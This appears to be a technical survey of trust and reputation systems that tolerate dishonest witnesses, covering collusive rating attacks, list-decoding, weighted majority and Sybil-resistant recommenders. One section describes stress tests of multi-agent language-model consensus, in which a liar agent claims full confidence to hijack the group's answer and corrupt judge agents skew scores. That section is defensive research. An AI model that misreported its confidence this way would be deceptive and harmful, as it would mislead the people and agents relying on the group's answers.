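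The new method was almost certain to do best in this test, since it assumed exactly the strategy the liars used. In the second experiment, the researchers generated 90 random lying strategies and mixed them with the worst case in varying proportions, with honest shares of 30% and 70% and ten orders per witness. The new method was still much closer to the best possible score than the other three. TRAVOS did worse as the mixture approached the worst case, while BLADE and MET hardly changed. But random strategies probably scatter lies over many answers, which is close to what the method assumes, so liars who all praise the same seller would have been a harder test.

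In the third experiment, the models had to estimate α themselves. Feeding the estimates from TRAVOS and MET into the new method gave better results than either model alone. MET estimated honesty more accurately, but TRAVOS combined reports better, so TRAVOS did better than MET when the honest share was below about 60% and worse above that.

### When the liars work together

Wang, Muller and colleagues extended the analysis to colluding liars in *Quantifying Robustness of Trust Systems against Collusive Unfair Rating Attacks*. In their model, each of n witnesses has independently had a good or a bad experience, with equal probability. The truster knows that f of them are colluding but not which ones. If everyone were honest, 100 witnesses would leak 100 bits.

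The researchers used this scale to measure the attacks in published tests of trust systems. In one test, liars who always gave high ratings made up 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the witnesses. With 100 witnesses, the leakage was 61.13, 39.69, 23.72 and 10.84 bits respectively. It remains substantial even with 80 liars because they never say "bad", so the truster can believe every complaint.

Liars could do far more damage. Since f liars can falsify at most f reports, the truth is always some list that differs from the reported one in at most f places. The liars do best if all such lists are equally likely, so that the truster has no reason to prefer any of them. The leakage is then n minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of such lists:

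n − log₂(C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, f)),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i witnesses out of n. For 100 witnesses, this formula gives the right-hand column:

| Liars among 100 witnesses | Leakage if liars always say "good" | Lowest possible leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 61.13 bits | 30.7 bits |
| 40 | 39.69 bits | 5.1 bits |
| 60 | 23.72 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 80 | 10.84 bits | practically 0 |

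The other published tests the researchers examined also used liars who always praised or always said the opposite of what they saw, and none of the tests was close to the worst case.

In the strongest strategy, the liars again sometimes tell the truth. With four witnesses and two liars, there are 11 possible lists. Both liars lie with probability 6/11, exactly one lies with probability 4/11, and both tell the truth with probability 1/11. This strategy leaks 0.54 bits, while always lying would leak 1.4 bits.

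Coordination adds little to an attack when the witnesses' experiences are unrelated. With 30 witnesses and ten liars, the strongest coordinated attack leaks 4.34 bits and the strongest uncoordinated one 4.38 bits, where leakage measures how well the truster can work out what each witness saw. In this setting, honest reports can't back one another up and the liars have no common story to imitate. Coordination may still matter when witnesses report on the same seller.

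Wang and colleagues recommend that every trust system assume the strongest attack. They argue that this loses little information when liars are few, and that trusting the reports is unsafe when liars are many. The table suggests that the loss isn't always small. With 20 liars who only praise, a truster who assumes the strongest attack can count on only half of the available information.

### Language models that are wrong and language models that lie

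Researchers now study the same problem in groups of language-model agents, programs that use a language model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Several agents answer the same question, exchange answers and settle on one, but some of them may be unreliable.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, reported that a group of agents could reach the right answer when six of its seven members (85.7%) were faulty. Their method, CP-WBFT, weights agents by confidence. Each agent first adopts any neighbour's answer that comes with more confidence than its own. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence and uses the number of supporters only to break ties.

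The faulty agents were weaker models that answered as well as they could, without trying to mislead. One version used GPT-3.5-turbo agents with one stronger GPT-4o-mini agent, and the other used Llama 3 agents with one stronger Llama 3.1 agent. The main tests used ten school maths problems and ten questions from a safety test, such as how to kill someone in a video game, where the model has to judge whether answering is harmless. Zheng and colleagues chose questions that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one wrong.

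In the version with GPT models, each agent stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. On the maths problems, between 59% and 70% of first answers were right. Only one agent in seven was the stronger model, so the supposedly faulty agents must have been right more than half the time. When every agent was linked to every other, the group got nine of the ten maths problems right, but only three of the ten safety questions.

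The perfect scores came from the version with Llama models, which didn't rely on what agents said about themselves. Instead, a small classifier called a *probe* used the model's internal activity during each answer to estimate whether that answer was right. The researchers trained the probes on answers they had already marked as right or wrong. The best probes judged 84% to 85% of new maths answers correctly and 93% to 95% of new safety answers. At first, only the stronger model was right. With the probes, the group chose the right answer to all ten questions in both tests, whatever the network. But in a star-shaped network with a weak model at the centre, only two of the seven agents ended up with the right answer themselves.

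The truster had evidence that no witness could easily forge, because it could look inside every agent, including the faulty ones, using a tool built from known answers. The classical one-third bound, which Zheng and colleagues say the result goes beyond, applies to participants who may tell different peers different things, and the weak models never did this.

### Agents that claim to be certain

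In May 2026, Lee and colleagues objected that CP-WBFT assumes faulty agents report their confidence honestly. If six honest agents are 95% confident and a liar claims 100%, the liar's answer has the highest average confidence and wins. The objection applies to the version in which agents state their own confidence. The probe version avoids it only if the truster can inspect every agent's internals and nobody has tampered with them.

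In the paper's own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent solves the problem, scores its own answer and each neighbour's from 0 to 1, and discards up to F of the neighbours that score lower than itself, starting with the lowest. F is the largest number of unreliable neighbours that the method allows for. The agent then reconsiders its answer using the remaining answers. The method does not use a liar's claimed confidence. Seven agents need 91 calls to a language model for six rounds.

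Lee and colleagues also require the network to have enough links that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. The filter then can't cut the network into isolated pieces. If at most F of an agent's neighbours are unreliable, every answer the agent keeps scores at least as high as the worst answer from a reliable agent. The agent assigns these scores itself, so the guarantee is only as good as its judgement.

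Most tests used four strong agents, two weak ones and one liar. The liar sent a weak model's answer to an unrelated question and claimed a confidence of 1. The table shows how often the strong agents were right before and after discussion when all the agents were linked. The two methods ran separately, so their accuracies before discussion differ slightly.

| Test and strong model | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
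|---|---|---|
| 100 maths problems (GPT-4o-mini) | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| 30 common-sense questions (GPT-5) | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025 competition maths (Qwen3-4B-Thinking) | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 competition maths (GPT-5.6 Sol, three liars and no weak agents) | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

A single liar ruined the confidence-weighted groups. The new method prevented this, but in all four tests the strong agents would have done slightly better by ignoring everyone else. The method did help in a separate test of small open models on 500 maths problems, where the strong agents improved from 68% to 72% and the weak ones from 42% to 55%.

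These tests don't show what happens when most agents lie, because four of the seven agents were always strong and honest. The liar was also easy to spot, since its answers belonged to other questions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of adversary, and that an overconfident agent may reject correct answers from its neighbours.

The method works because an agent can check a maths answer by solving the problem itself. Reasoning can't confirm a report that a seller delivered late last month, and the receiving agent's judgement adds much less to most of the testimony that reputation systems handle.

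*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes a system in which some agents write answers, others score them on five criteria, and the geometric median combines the scores. In a test on one question, Jo and Park started with eight honest judges and added up to seven corrupt ones, who gave full marks to a corrupt agent's answer and zero to all the others. The system still chose a correct answer with up to six corrupt judges, but with seven it chose the corrupt answer, even though eight of the 15 judges were honest.

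When fewer than half the judges are corrupt, the geometric median limits how far they can move a score, but it doesn't guarantee that the best answer keeps the highest score. With three or more corrupt judges, some honest answers scored below the corrupt one. The honest judges weren't fully reliable either. Before Jo and Park added more corrupt judges, one wrong answer had a combined score of 83 out of 100, while a correct answer had 56.

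## Short lists of answers and a few trusted checks

Testimony alone can't guarantee a single right answer when the honest share α is below one half and the liars coordinate. But a method can still guarantee a short list that includes the right answer, and the truster can then choose from the list by making a few observations of its own.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) study both steps in *Learning from Untrusted Data*. They call a problem *list-decodable* if a method can return at most m answers, at least one of which is within a stated tolerance of the truth. In *semi-verified learning*, the truster has n reports, of which an unknown subset of αn are honest and the rest could be anything. It also has a few trusted checks, which are observations it knows to be sound.

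### Why the list has about 1/α entries

Suppose 100 witnesses report how many days a seller takes to deliver, and the truster knows that at least 20 of them are honest. The honest reports cluster around the true figure, say 5 days. The truster doesn't know which cluster is honest, but it can ignore any with fewer than 20 members. Since 100 reports can form at most five separate clusters that large, the other 80 witnesses can add at most four false answers even if they all lie, for example by forming groups of 20 around 2, 9, 14 and 20 days.

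If all 80 liars give the same answer, the list has two entries, and the truster has to keep both the one with 20 supporters and the one with 80. If the liars split into eight groups of ten, only the honest group of 20 is large enough to keep.

A set of n reports can contain at most 1/α separate groups of size αn. A list of fewer than 1/α answers can't be safe, as Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017) point out in *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians*. If the reports come from 1/α groups that are far apart, any group could be the honest one, so the list needs an answer close to each.

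Some honest reports will stray from the cluster. Charikar and colleagues allow for this by accepting any cluster with at least (1 − s)αn members, where s is the share of honest witnesses allowed to stray. Their method picks clusters that don't overlap until no more can be added, which gives at most 1/((1 − s)α) clusters. With n = 100, α = 0.2 and s = 0.2, a cluster needs 16 members and the list can have six entries. When the method stops, the honest cluster must overlap one of the picked clusters, or the method could have added it, so the centre of that picked cluster is close to the truth.

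Clusters are harder to find when reports have many components. Filters designed for a dishonest minority remove reports far from the median, but when most witnesses lie, the median may itself be false. Diakonikolas and colleagues replace the filter with a *multifilter*, which can split the reports into several overlapping sets and guarantees that at least one set has a larger share of honest reports than before. Repeating this produces the list of answers.

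### How close the best answer is

Suppose the honest reports have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. Charikar and colleagues prove that the truster can make a list of about 1/α answers, at least one of which has an error of at most order σ/√α, apart from a logarithmic factor. This bound doesn't depend on the number of components, though the truster needs more reports when there are more of them. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that if the truster knows nothing else about the honest reports, no list whose length depends only on α can improve on σ/√α by more than a constant factor.

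The error arises because liars can place reports close to some of the honest ones, so a cluster may contain only part of the honest group. The average of an α fraction of a group can be up to σ√((1 − α)/α) away from the average of the whole group, which is 2σ for α = 0.2 and about 10σ for α = 0.01. A bell curve has fewer extreme values, so its top 20% averages only 1.4σ above the centre and its top 1% only 2.7σ. The best possible error for bell-shaped reports is therefore smaller, of order σ√(log(1/α)), although Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that no fast algorithm can achieve it.

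### How many checks it takes to choose

Charikar and colleagues expect a truster to need about log m checks to choose among m answers. To see why, suppose the 100 witnesses have all dealt with the same 1,000 sellers. The 20 honest witnesses describe the sellers correctly, and the liars form four groups of 20, each with its own false account. Every account divides the sellers into good ones, whose orders go well 90% of the time, and bad ones, whose orders go well 10% of the time. Any two accounts disagree on half of the sellers.

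The truster picks sellers at random and checks them. If a check always reveals whether a seller is good, each check has a one-in-two chance of ruling out any given false account. After k checks, the chance that any of the four false accounts remains is at most 4/2ᵏ, which is below 1% after nine checks.

If a check is a single order, luck can mislead the truster, so it should choose the account that predicted the most orders correctly. Compared with any particular false account, the true one gains a point with probability 0.45, loses one with probability 0.05 and otherwise ties. A standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, limits the chance that the false account is level or ahead after k orders to

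(0.5 + 2√(0.45 × 0.05))ᵏ = 0.8ᵏ.

With four false accounts, 27 orders bring the total risk below 1%.

| Honest share | Accounts on the list | Perfect checks needed | Single orders needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 9 | 27 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 31 |
| 2% | 50 | 13 | 39 |
| 0.2% | 500 | 16 | 49 |

Doubling the number of accounts requires only one more perfect check or about three more orders. The truster also learns about all 1,000 sellers from 27 orders, whereas without witnesses it would have to buy from each one.

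Checks and lists are partly interchangeable. If a method needs k checks and none are available, the truster can pick k witnesses at random and treat their reports as checks. All k are honest with probability αᵏ, so about (1/α)ᵏ attempts will probably include one with only honest witnesses. Each attempt adds one answer to the list, so for α = 0.2 and k = 3 the list has about 125 answers.

More checks don't necessarily make the chosen answer more accurate. According to *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025), the error in typical semi-verified learning results depends on α but not on the number of trusted observations.

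### Finding the best items when most raters are unreliable

In the example, every witness had dealt with every seller, but real raters each see only a few items. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) covers this case, with n raters judging m items, each with a quality between 0 and 1. At least αn raters are reliable, meaning their ratings match the truster's on average and their errors are independent. The others can collude and know how the reliable raters behave. The truster wants to select a share β of the items, with an average quality at most τ below that of the true best βm items.

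Any two raters will almost certainly have no items in common, so the truster can't group them by comparing their ratings directly. Instead, an algorithm estimates every rater's complete list of favourites from the overall pattern:

1. It assigns each item to each rater with probability k/m, then removes assignments until no rater and no item has more than 2k.
2. Once the ratings are in, it fills in a table M with a row for each rater and a column for each item. Each entry is between 0 and 1 and estimates whether the item is among that rater's favourites.
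3. It chooses the entries that put the most weight on highly rated items, subject to two limits. Each row can add up to at most βm, and the table's *nuclear norm* can be at most (2/(ατ))√(αβnm).

The nuclear norm is the sum of the table's singular values, and it is small when the rows follow only a few different patterns. Reliable raters have the same favourites, so their rows are identical and add only √(αβnm) to the norm. Liars can form 1/α such groups with different favourites, so the limit on the norm has to be at least 1/α times that amount. The extra factor of 2/τ reduces the liars' influence over the reliable raters' rows, though Steinhardt and colleagues don't know whether it is necessary.

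The limit on each row stops a spammer from gaining extra influence by giving top marks to a random half of the items. If only a tenth of the items are good, the spammer would have more influence without the limit than an honest rater, who gives few high ratings.

A second algorithm then uses the truster's own judgement:

1. After all the raters have finished, the truster rates about k₀ random items.
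2. The algorithm gives each row of M a score by adding up the truster's ratings, each multiplied by the row's entry for that item.
3. It averages the αn rows with the highest scores, which gives each item a value between 0 and 1.
4. It lays these values end to end as segments of a line, picks a random starting point u between 0 and 1, and selects the items at u, u + 1, u + 2 and so on. This selects each item with a probability equal to its value and never selects more than βm items.
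5. It tests the selection against another set of ratings by the truster, and repeats the random step if the selection is clearly worse than the averaged rows.

The αn rows can include liars' rows, because a liar whose row matches the truster's taste is as useful as a reliable rater. The method can therefore find good items without identifying who is honest.

Steinhardt and colleagues prove that, with as many items as raters, this works with 99% probability if k is at least of order 1/(βα³τ⁴) and k₀ is at least of order log(1/(αβτ))/(βτ²). Neither bound depends on the number of raters. If there are more items than raters, the required k also grows in proportion to m/n, because somebody has to rate every item.

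The work required is constant but can be very large. For α = 0.2, β = 0.2 and τ = 0.1, leaving out constant factors, each rater has to rate 6.25 million items and the truster about 2,800. Halving the tolerance τ multiplies each rater's work by 16. Steinhardt and colleagues say that their figure for raters can probably be improved, and hope for one of order log(1/α)/(min(α, β)τ²), which is about 800 here. The truster's number of ratings is already close to the minimum. When α is no larger than β, every method needs at least order 1/(βτ²) ratings by the truster, or 500 in this example.

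The truster has to rate some items itself when α is below one half. Steinhardt and colleagues describe liars who rate exactly like the reliable raters, except that they have shuffled the items. For example, the liars give item 437 the rating that the reliable raters give item 1. As in the two-worlds argument, only the truster's own ratings can distinguish the two groups.

### Checking the items that witnesses dispute

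Random checks can easily miss a lie about a few items. Suppose the 80 liars tell the truth about 990 of the 1,000 sellers and lie about the other ten. With 27 random checks, the truster has only a 24% chance of checking any of the ten. But it can see which sellers the witnesses disagree about and check those first.

*Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) uses this idea to train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into two classes, on labels from paid workers. A share α of the workers are always right, and the rest may answer anything. The truster can also ask an expert, who is always right, about a few examples.

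Suppose 20 of 100 workers are always right. Any answer with more than 80 supporters must then be correct, since at least one of them is always right. If at least ten workers disagree with the majority, the truster asks the expert and drops everyone who was wrong. This removes at least ten liars and none of the perfect workers, so the truster needs the expert at most eight times before all 80 liars are gone. Awasthi and colleagues prove that if a fraction α of the workers is perfect, 2/α expert answers are enough, and that one is enough when α is close to one half, such as 0.4. No worker has to label more than about 1/α examples.

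The method drops an honest worker after a single mistake. Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, allow honest workers to make occasional errors and still need only a constant number of expert answers when, for example, 80% of workers are adversarial. But the honest workers' error rate must be below α/16, where α is the fraction of workers who are honest, or 1.25% in this example. Reports about single orders don't meet this condition, because when a seller succeeds on 90% of orders, about one honest customer in ten gets a bad one. Zeng and Shen also mention that more than 60% of people, with no sign of collusion, confidently gave the wrong answer when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania.

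### Very small honest shares

With enough witnesses, a few checks can be useful even when almost everyone lies. In Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, each witness gives a good/bad verdict on r randomly chosen items, and honest verdicts are wrong with probability p. A constant number of checks is enough to get nearly all the items right if

α > 1/(2 − 2p)ʳ.

If honest witnesses make no mistakes and each rates ten items, the share of witnesses who are honest only has to exceed 1 in 1,024. If honest witnesses make errors 10% of the time, it has to exceed about 1 in 357.

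When p = 0, this is the 1/k threshold for worthless reports, since r items have k = 2ʳ possible combinations of verdicts. Above this threshold, the true verdicts on any r items appear in more than 1/2ʳ of the reports, so the truster can rule out every combination that appears in 1/2ʳ of them or fewer. There is always at least one such combination. This limits how many substantially different answers remain for the whole set of items, and the limit doesn't depend on the number of items.

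For example, suppose each witness rates two items, and every combination except "both good" and "both bad" is ruled out. Then either all the items are good or all are bad, and a single check shows which. But if the only combination ruled out is "all r items are bad", up to r − 1 bad items could be anywhere among the good ones, and a few random checks are unlikely to find them.

The drawback is that the number of witnesses must exceed the number of items raised to the power r, where r is the number of items each witness rates. For 1,000 sellers, that means more than a million witnesses if each rates two, and more than 10³⁰ if each rates ten.

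### Longer lists and smaller errors

A list of about 1/α answers can leave a large error in the best one. In November 2025, Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that a longer list can make the error as small as the truster likes. If honest reports follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the list needs about

L = exp(log²(1/α)/τ²)

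answers to include one within τ of the truth. Constant factors in the exponent aside, no method can do with fewer.

The list grows because the same reports can support many candidate answers that are close together. When two candidates are far apart, hardly any report could be honest under both, so each needs its own αn reports.

For α = 0.2 and ignoring constants, the list has 13 answers at τ = 1, about 32,000 at τ = 0.5 and more than 10¹¹² at τ = 0.1. Trusted checks can still be used to choose from such lists, since the number needed is of order log L/τ², where L is the length of the list. This comes to about 41 checks at τ = 0.5 and 26,000 at τ = 0.1.

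A truster could also ignore the witnesses and average about d/τ² of its own checks, where d is the number of components in a report. Using the witnesses saves work only if d is larger than log L, which is about 10 for τ = 0.5 and 260 for τ = 0.1. For a single number, such as one seller's delivery time, the truster needs fewer checks if it ignores the witnesses.

The number of reports required is a more serious obstacle. When α and τ are fixed, the number Chen and colleagues' algorithm needs grows only polynomially with d, but the algorithm also needs about e^L reports, which is impractical even for τ = 0.5.

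The result also depends on knowing exactly how much honest reports vary. Charikar and colleagues consider a truster who knows only an upper limit σ on the standard deviation of honest reports. For α = 0.2, they prove that reducing the error below σ/4 takes at least (d − 2)/log₂(1/α) checks, however many witnesses report. With d = 100 components, that is more than 42 checks.

### When the assumptions fail

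All these guarantees assume that honest witnesses agree apart from noise. Suppose 12 of the 20 honest witnesses live in the seller's country and 8 live overseas, and the two groups wait for different lengths of time. A truster who ignores clusters with fewer than 20 members discards both groups. To keep both, it has to lower the threshold to 8, which allows up to 12 clusters.

The checks can make this an advantage. A truster who orders from within the seller's country will find that the 12 domestic witnesses predict its experience best, so theirs is the answer it needs. Meister and Valiant suggest using their method this way. For example, a company whose large survey doesn't record who is a student could pay a few students to rate some products, then use their ratings to extract the preferences of all the students in the survey.

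Smaller differences between honest witnesses can't be removed. Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, consider sources that each supply s observations, such as customers who have each placed s orders. If honest sources can differ from the truth by up to ω, the error is at least

ω + ε/√(2s),

where the error is the sum of the differences over all possible outcomes. With ω = 0.1, s = 100 and 40% of sources corrupt, this is about 0.13, however many sources there are. All the honest sources might be off in the same direction, and nothing in their reports would show it. The truster's own checks could.

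The truster also needs a lower limit on α. If it assumes 30% when the honest share is 20%, it looks for clusters of 30 and discards the honest cluster of 20. The 80 liars can then form two groups of 40, making every answer on the list false. Assuming too little is safer but takes more work. In the seller example, a truster who assumes 5% has up to 20 accounts to choose from and needs 34 orders instead of 27. The increase is larger in other methods. Steinhardt and colleagues' bound on each rater's work rises 64-fold when α falls from 20% to 5%.

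Checks can show that a limit was too high. In the seller example, the true account predicts about 24 of 27 orders correctly and a false one about 13 or 14. If no account does better than 14, the true account is probably missing from the list.

Finally, the liars must not be able to influence the checks. If they know which 27 sellers the truster will check, they can tell the truth about those and lie about the other 973, and their account will match the checks as well as the honest one. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore have the truster choose and rate its items only after all the raters have finished. Even then, a seller who is colluding with the liars may recognise a test order and deliver it perfectly, so the truster's orders need to look like anyone else's.

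## Judging witnesses by outcomes over time

A truster that keeps trading usually finds out whether its orders went well. This *outcome feedback* lets it score each witness's past advice, so it doesn't need to know how many witnesses lie. Not knowing leads it to make some mistakes, but several methods guarantee a limit on how many bad decisions liars can cause, even if almost every witness is corrupt.

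### One reliable witness among 1,000

Suppose a truster considers one order a day. Each morning, 1,000 witnesses predict whether the order will go well, and each evening the truster learns whether it did. One witness is always right. The other 999 may say anything and coordinate their lies.

The truster can follow the majority of the witnesses who have not yet been wrong. Whenever this *halving rule* leads to a mistake, at least half of those witnesses were wrong, and the truster drops them. If there are 1,000 witnesses and one is always right, at most 500 remain after the first mistake, then 250, 125, 62, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1. The last one is the reliable witness, so the truster makes at most nine mistakes, however long it goes on trading. With n witnesses, the limit is log₂ n rounded down, which is 19 for a million witnesses.

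The two-worlds argument doesn't apply here, because outcomes distinguish the two worlds. The liars can still choose when to lie, and they cause the most mistakes if about half of the remaining liars lie, and are exposed, each time.

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) shows that if k of the n witnesses are always right, the limit on mistakes falls to log₂(n/k), or log₂(1/α), where α = k/n is the honest share. The truster makes no mistakes if more than half of the witnesses are honest, at most three if 10% are, and at most six if 1% are. If the honest share falls just below one half, the truster makes at most one mistake, whereas it would lose the whole guarantee if it relied on testimony alone.

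### Honest witnesses who make mistakes

The halving rule drops a witness after one wrong prediction, and honest witnesses will get some wrong because even a good seller sometimes fails. The truster could readmit everybody whenever the list is empty, but could then make about 1,000 mistakes if the best of 1,000 witnesses makes 100.

Littlestone and Warmuth's *weighted majority* rule reduces a witness's influence gradually. Every witness starts with a weight of 1, and the truster follows the side with the larger total weight. When the truster makes a mistake, it multiplies each wrong witness's weight by a fixed number β between 0 and 1. Setting β to 0 gives the halving rule.

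The proof compares the total weight with the weight of the best witness. When the truster makes a mistake, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, so the total shrinks to at most (1 + β)/2 of its previous value. If the best witness makes m mistakes, its own weight never falls below βᵐ, and the total can't be smaller than that. The truster's mistakes therefore number at most

(log n + m log(1/β)) / log(2/(1 + β)).

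For 1,000 witnesses, this gives:

| Mistakes by the best witness | Truster's limit with β = 0.5 | Truster's limit with β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 134 |
| 10 | 48 | 155 |
| 100 | 264 | 340 |
| 1,000 | 2,433 | 2,188 |

A low β reduces liars' influence quickly, while a high β works better over a long period with fallible witnesses. The limit on the truster's mistakes hardly depends on the number of liars. With β = 0.5, having a million times as many witnesses would raise it by only 48. If the best of 1,000 witnesses makes 100 mistakes, the limit is 264, and it falls only to 246 if 200 of the witnesses are as good as the best one. Most of the truster's mistakes come from the honest witnesses' errors.

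Even with β close to 1, the truster may make about twice as many mistakes as the best witness, because liars with 51% of the weight mislead it every time. Littlestone and Warmuth remove this factor of two by having the truster follow one witness at random, chosen with probability proportional to its weight. Liars with 51% of the weight then succeed only 51% of the time, and in the long run the truster's expected error rate can get arbitrarily close to the best witness's.

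### Voters who comment on a few items

The weighted majority rule assumes that every witness comments on every order and that the truster learns every outcome. Neither assumption holds on a news site, where readers each vote on a few stories and learn the outcomes only for the stories they open. *DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2009) describes a method for this situation that also withstands very large numbers of fake accounts.

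In their model, a reader called Alice repeatedly picks a story from a new set, of which at least a share p are good by her standards. Other accounts have voted for the stories they claim to like. Some honest voters, called guides, share Alice's taste. All other accounts may be fake and may coordinate. Alice counts a loss whenever she reads a bad story. DSybil works as follows:

1. Every voter starts with a trust of 0.
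2. If the voters for a story have a total trust of at least 1, the story is *overwhelming*. DSybil recommends any overwhelming story, or a random story if there are none.
3. If Alice likes a story that was not overwhelming, its voters with zero trust share 0.5 equally between them. DSybil then doubles the trust of everyone who voted for the story.
4. If Alice dislikes a story, DSybil halves the trust of everyone who voted for it.

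Nobody gains trust when Alice likes an overwhelming story, because she would probably have found it without any one of those votes. Otherwise, fake accounts could gain trust by voting for every popular story, which helps no one, and then use that trust to promote bad stories one account at a time. Yu and colleagues show that Alice's loss would then grow in proportion to the number of fakes. A trial period for new accounts wouldn't prevent this, because a fake account could vote correctly ten times, without helping Alice, and then cheat.

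The exception also lets fake accounts keep guides from gaining trust, by voting for a good story until its support is overwhelming. But this requires them to give Alice a good recommendation.

### Why the loss is of order D log M

Alice's expected loss is at most of order D log M, where M is the largest number of fake votes on any one story and D is the smallest number of guides who together voted for a given share of the good stories, such as 60%. Yu and colleagues call D the dimension. The bound holds even if the attacker uses new accounts every day, and DSybil doesn't need to know M or D.

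The logarithm appears because trust grows by doubling. When a guide first gains trust, it may have to share the 0.5 with M fake voters, so it can start with as little as about 0.5/M. Its trust doubles each time Alice likes a non-overwhelming story it voted for. After about log₂ M doublings its trust reaches 1, and any story it votes for from then on is overwhelming. All D guides reach this point after about D log₂ M such non-overwhelming stories, and a random pick has a fixed chance of being such a story. Fake accounts can also make bad stories overwhelming, but they lose half their trust each time and can regain it only by voting for good stories when Alice needs help.

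Suppose D is 5 for a coverage of 60%, half of the stories are good, and up to 1,000 honest people vote on each story. With a million fake votes per story, Yu and colleagues' formula limits Alice's expected loss to about 730 bad stories over her time on the site. With ten billion fake votes per story, the limit is 1,200.

No method can do better than order D log M. Suppose there is one guide, and each day there is one good story and one bad story. Half of the fakes vote for the good story with the guide, and the other half vote for the bad one. Alice has no reason to prefer either, so she picks the bad story half the time. She can then ignore the fakes who voted for it, but the remaining fakes split again the next day. This can go on for log₂ M days, with Alice picking half a bad story per day on average, and the fakes can repeat it for each of the D guides. In the example with ten billion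 fakes, the lower limit is about 83 bad stories. "Optimal" means that the loss grows at the right rate, but the upper and lower limits still differ by a factor of about 14.

D also depends on how active the guides are. If each guide votes on twice as many stories, about half as many guides are enough, so the loss limit also halves. Doubling the number of honest voters without changing their voting habits only offsets a doubling of the fakes, which changes the logarithm by one step. So a few regular voters are more useful to Alice than many occasional ones.

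### The test on Digg

Yu and colleagues estimated D from votes on Digg, a news site where readers voted for stories. The data covered 496,622 users, 36,103 stories and nearly 45 million votes between August 2007 and July 2008. They assumed that only one user in 100 shares Alice's taste and picked those users at random. Fewer than five of them were enough to cover 60% of the stories. About 240 would have been needed if everyone had voted equally often, but a few users voted far more than the rest. D stayed at around five even after they removed the 100 most active voters.

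In a hypothetical DSybil example, Alice reads 20 stories a day from 100 good ones and 100 bad ones. Each story has an average of 1,239 honest votes, only about 12 of them from people who share Alice's taste. With up to ten billion fake votes on each story, at most about 12% of her recommendations would be bad. That figure would fall to 6% if she had used DSybil for a day before the attack began, and to 4% if she had used it for a month. Prior use helps because the guides gain their first trust without having to share it with billions of fakes. With no attack, 1.3% of recommendations were bad.

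The researchers calculated the 12% from their formula instead of simulating an attack, so it covers the worst the fakes could do. Their simulated attacks caused smaller losses. But they invented the bad stories, because Digg showed only positive votes, and the result depends on a few people voting a lot. Yu and colleagues found the same uneven voting in data from a programming news site, two film-rating services and a book-rating site.

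### Limiting each witness to what it has earned

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes the Influence Limiter, a system that caps the harm each witness can do. It predicts how much a user will like an item and updates the prediction as each witness's rating arrives. When the user later rates the item, the system checks how much each witness's rating moved the prediction towards or away from the user's own rating. Witnesses gain credit for reducing the error and lose it for increasing the error.

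Before applying a rating, the system shrinks its influence so that the witness can't do more harm than its past net help plus a small allowance. To limit the total net damage from f fake identities to c, the system sets the allowance to c/f, since each identity can then do at most c/f more harm than good. The guarantee holds for any number of honest raters.

Limiting the influence of new witnesses means the system also ignores part of what honest newcomers say. With c = 1 and f = 1,000, a new witness starts with a limit of 0.001, however good its information is. If each helpful rating doubled that limit, the witness would need ten of them to reach 1. Resnick and Sami prove that the total information lost per honest witness is at most of order log(f/c), so with c = 1, protecting against a million fakes instead of 1,000 only doubles the bound.

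They also prove that every system with this protection must lose information of the same order in the worst case, because some witnesses who guess at random will have good records by luck. If 1,024 witnesses flip coins to predict whether outcomes will be good or bad, on average one will be right ten times in a row. A truster who may face 1,000 fake witnesses therefore can't give much credit for ten correct predictions. If the number of fakes is unlimited, some guesser will match any record, so a system with a fixed limit on damage must ignore everyone.

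A variant of weighted majority avoids this result by letting the limit on mistakes grow with the number of witnesses who join before the first reliable one. Littlestone and Warmuth designed it for an endless list of predictors, and it would also suit witnesses listed in the order they joined. The i-th witness starts with a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), so the weights add up to 1 however long the list is. With β = 0.5, if the 1,000th witness to join is always right, the truster makes at most 50 mistakes, however many accounts an attacker opens afterwards. If a billion fake witnesses join before the first reliable one, the limit rises to 146.

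Resnick and Sami measure only a rating's immediate effect on the prediction. A witness could post a rating that looks harmless at the time but misleads the system once it is combined with later ratings. Resnick and Sami leave defences against this to future work.

### When every user has only a few experiences

These methods let one truster learn from its own outcomes, which takes time. In a large community, two users may deal with each other only once, and most never meet. In *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, Christiano (2014) asks how well honest users can do by pooling their experiences when most of the community may be dishonest.

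The model has N users and T rounds. In each round, two users get a chance to deal with each other, and everyone sees who they are. If both agree, each receives a payoff between −ρ and ρ, where ρ is the largest amount at stake in a single deal. Each user sees only their own payoff and has to rely on the other user to report theirs. For example, Alice can give up 1 to do Bob a favour that will be worth either 0 or 3 to him, and 1.5 on average. If Bob reports that he got nothing, he may have been unlucky, he may be lying, or Alice may never have done the favour.

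Christiano compares the honest users' total payoff with what they would have earned by always dealing with one another and never with anyone else. The protocol guarantees that they fall short of this benchmark by at most order

ρ(NT²)^(1/3).

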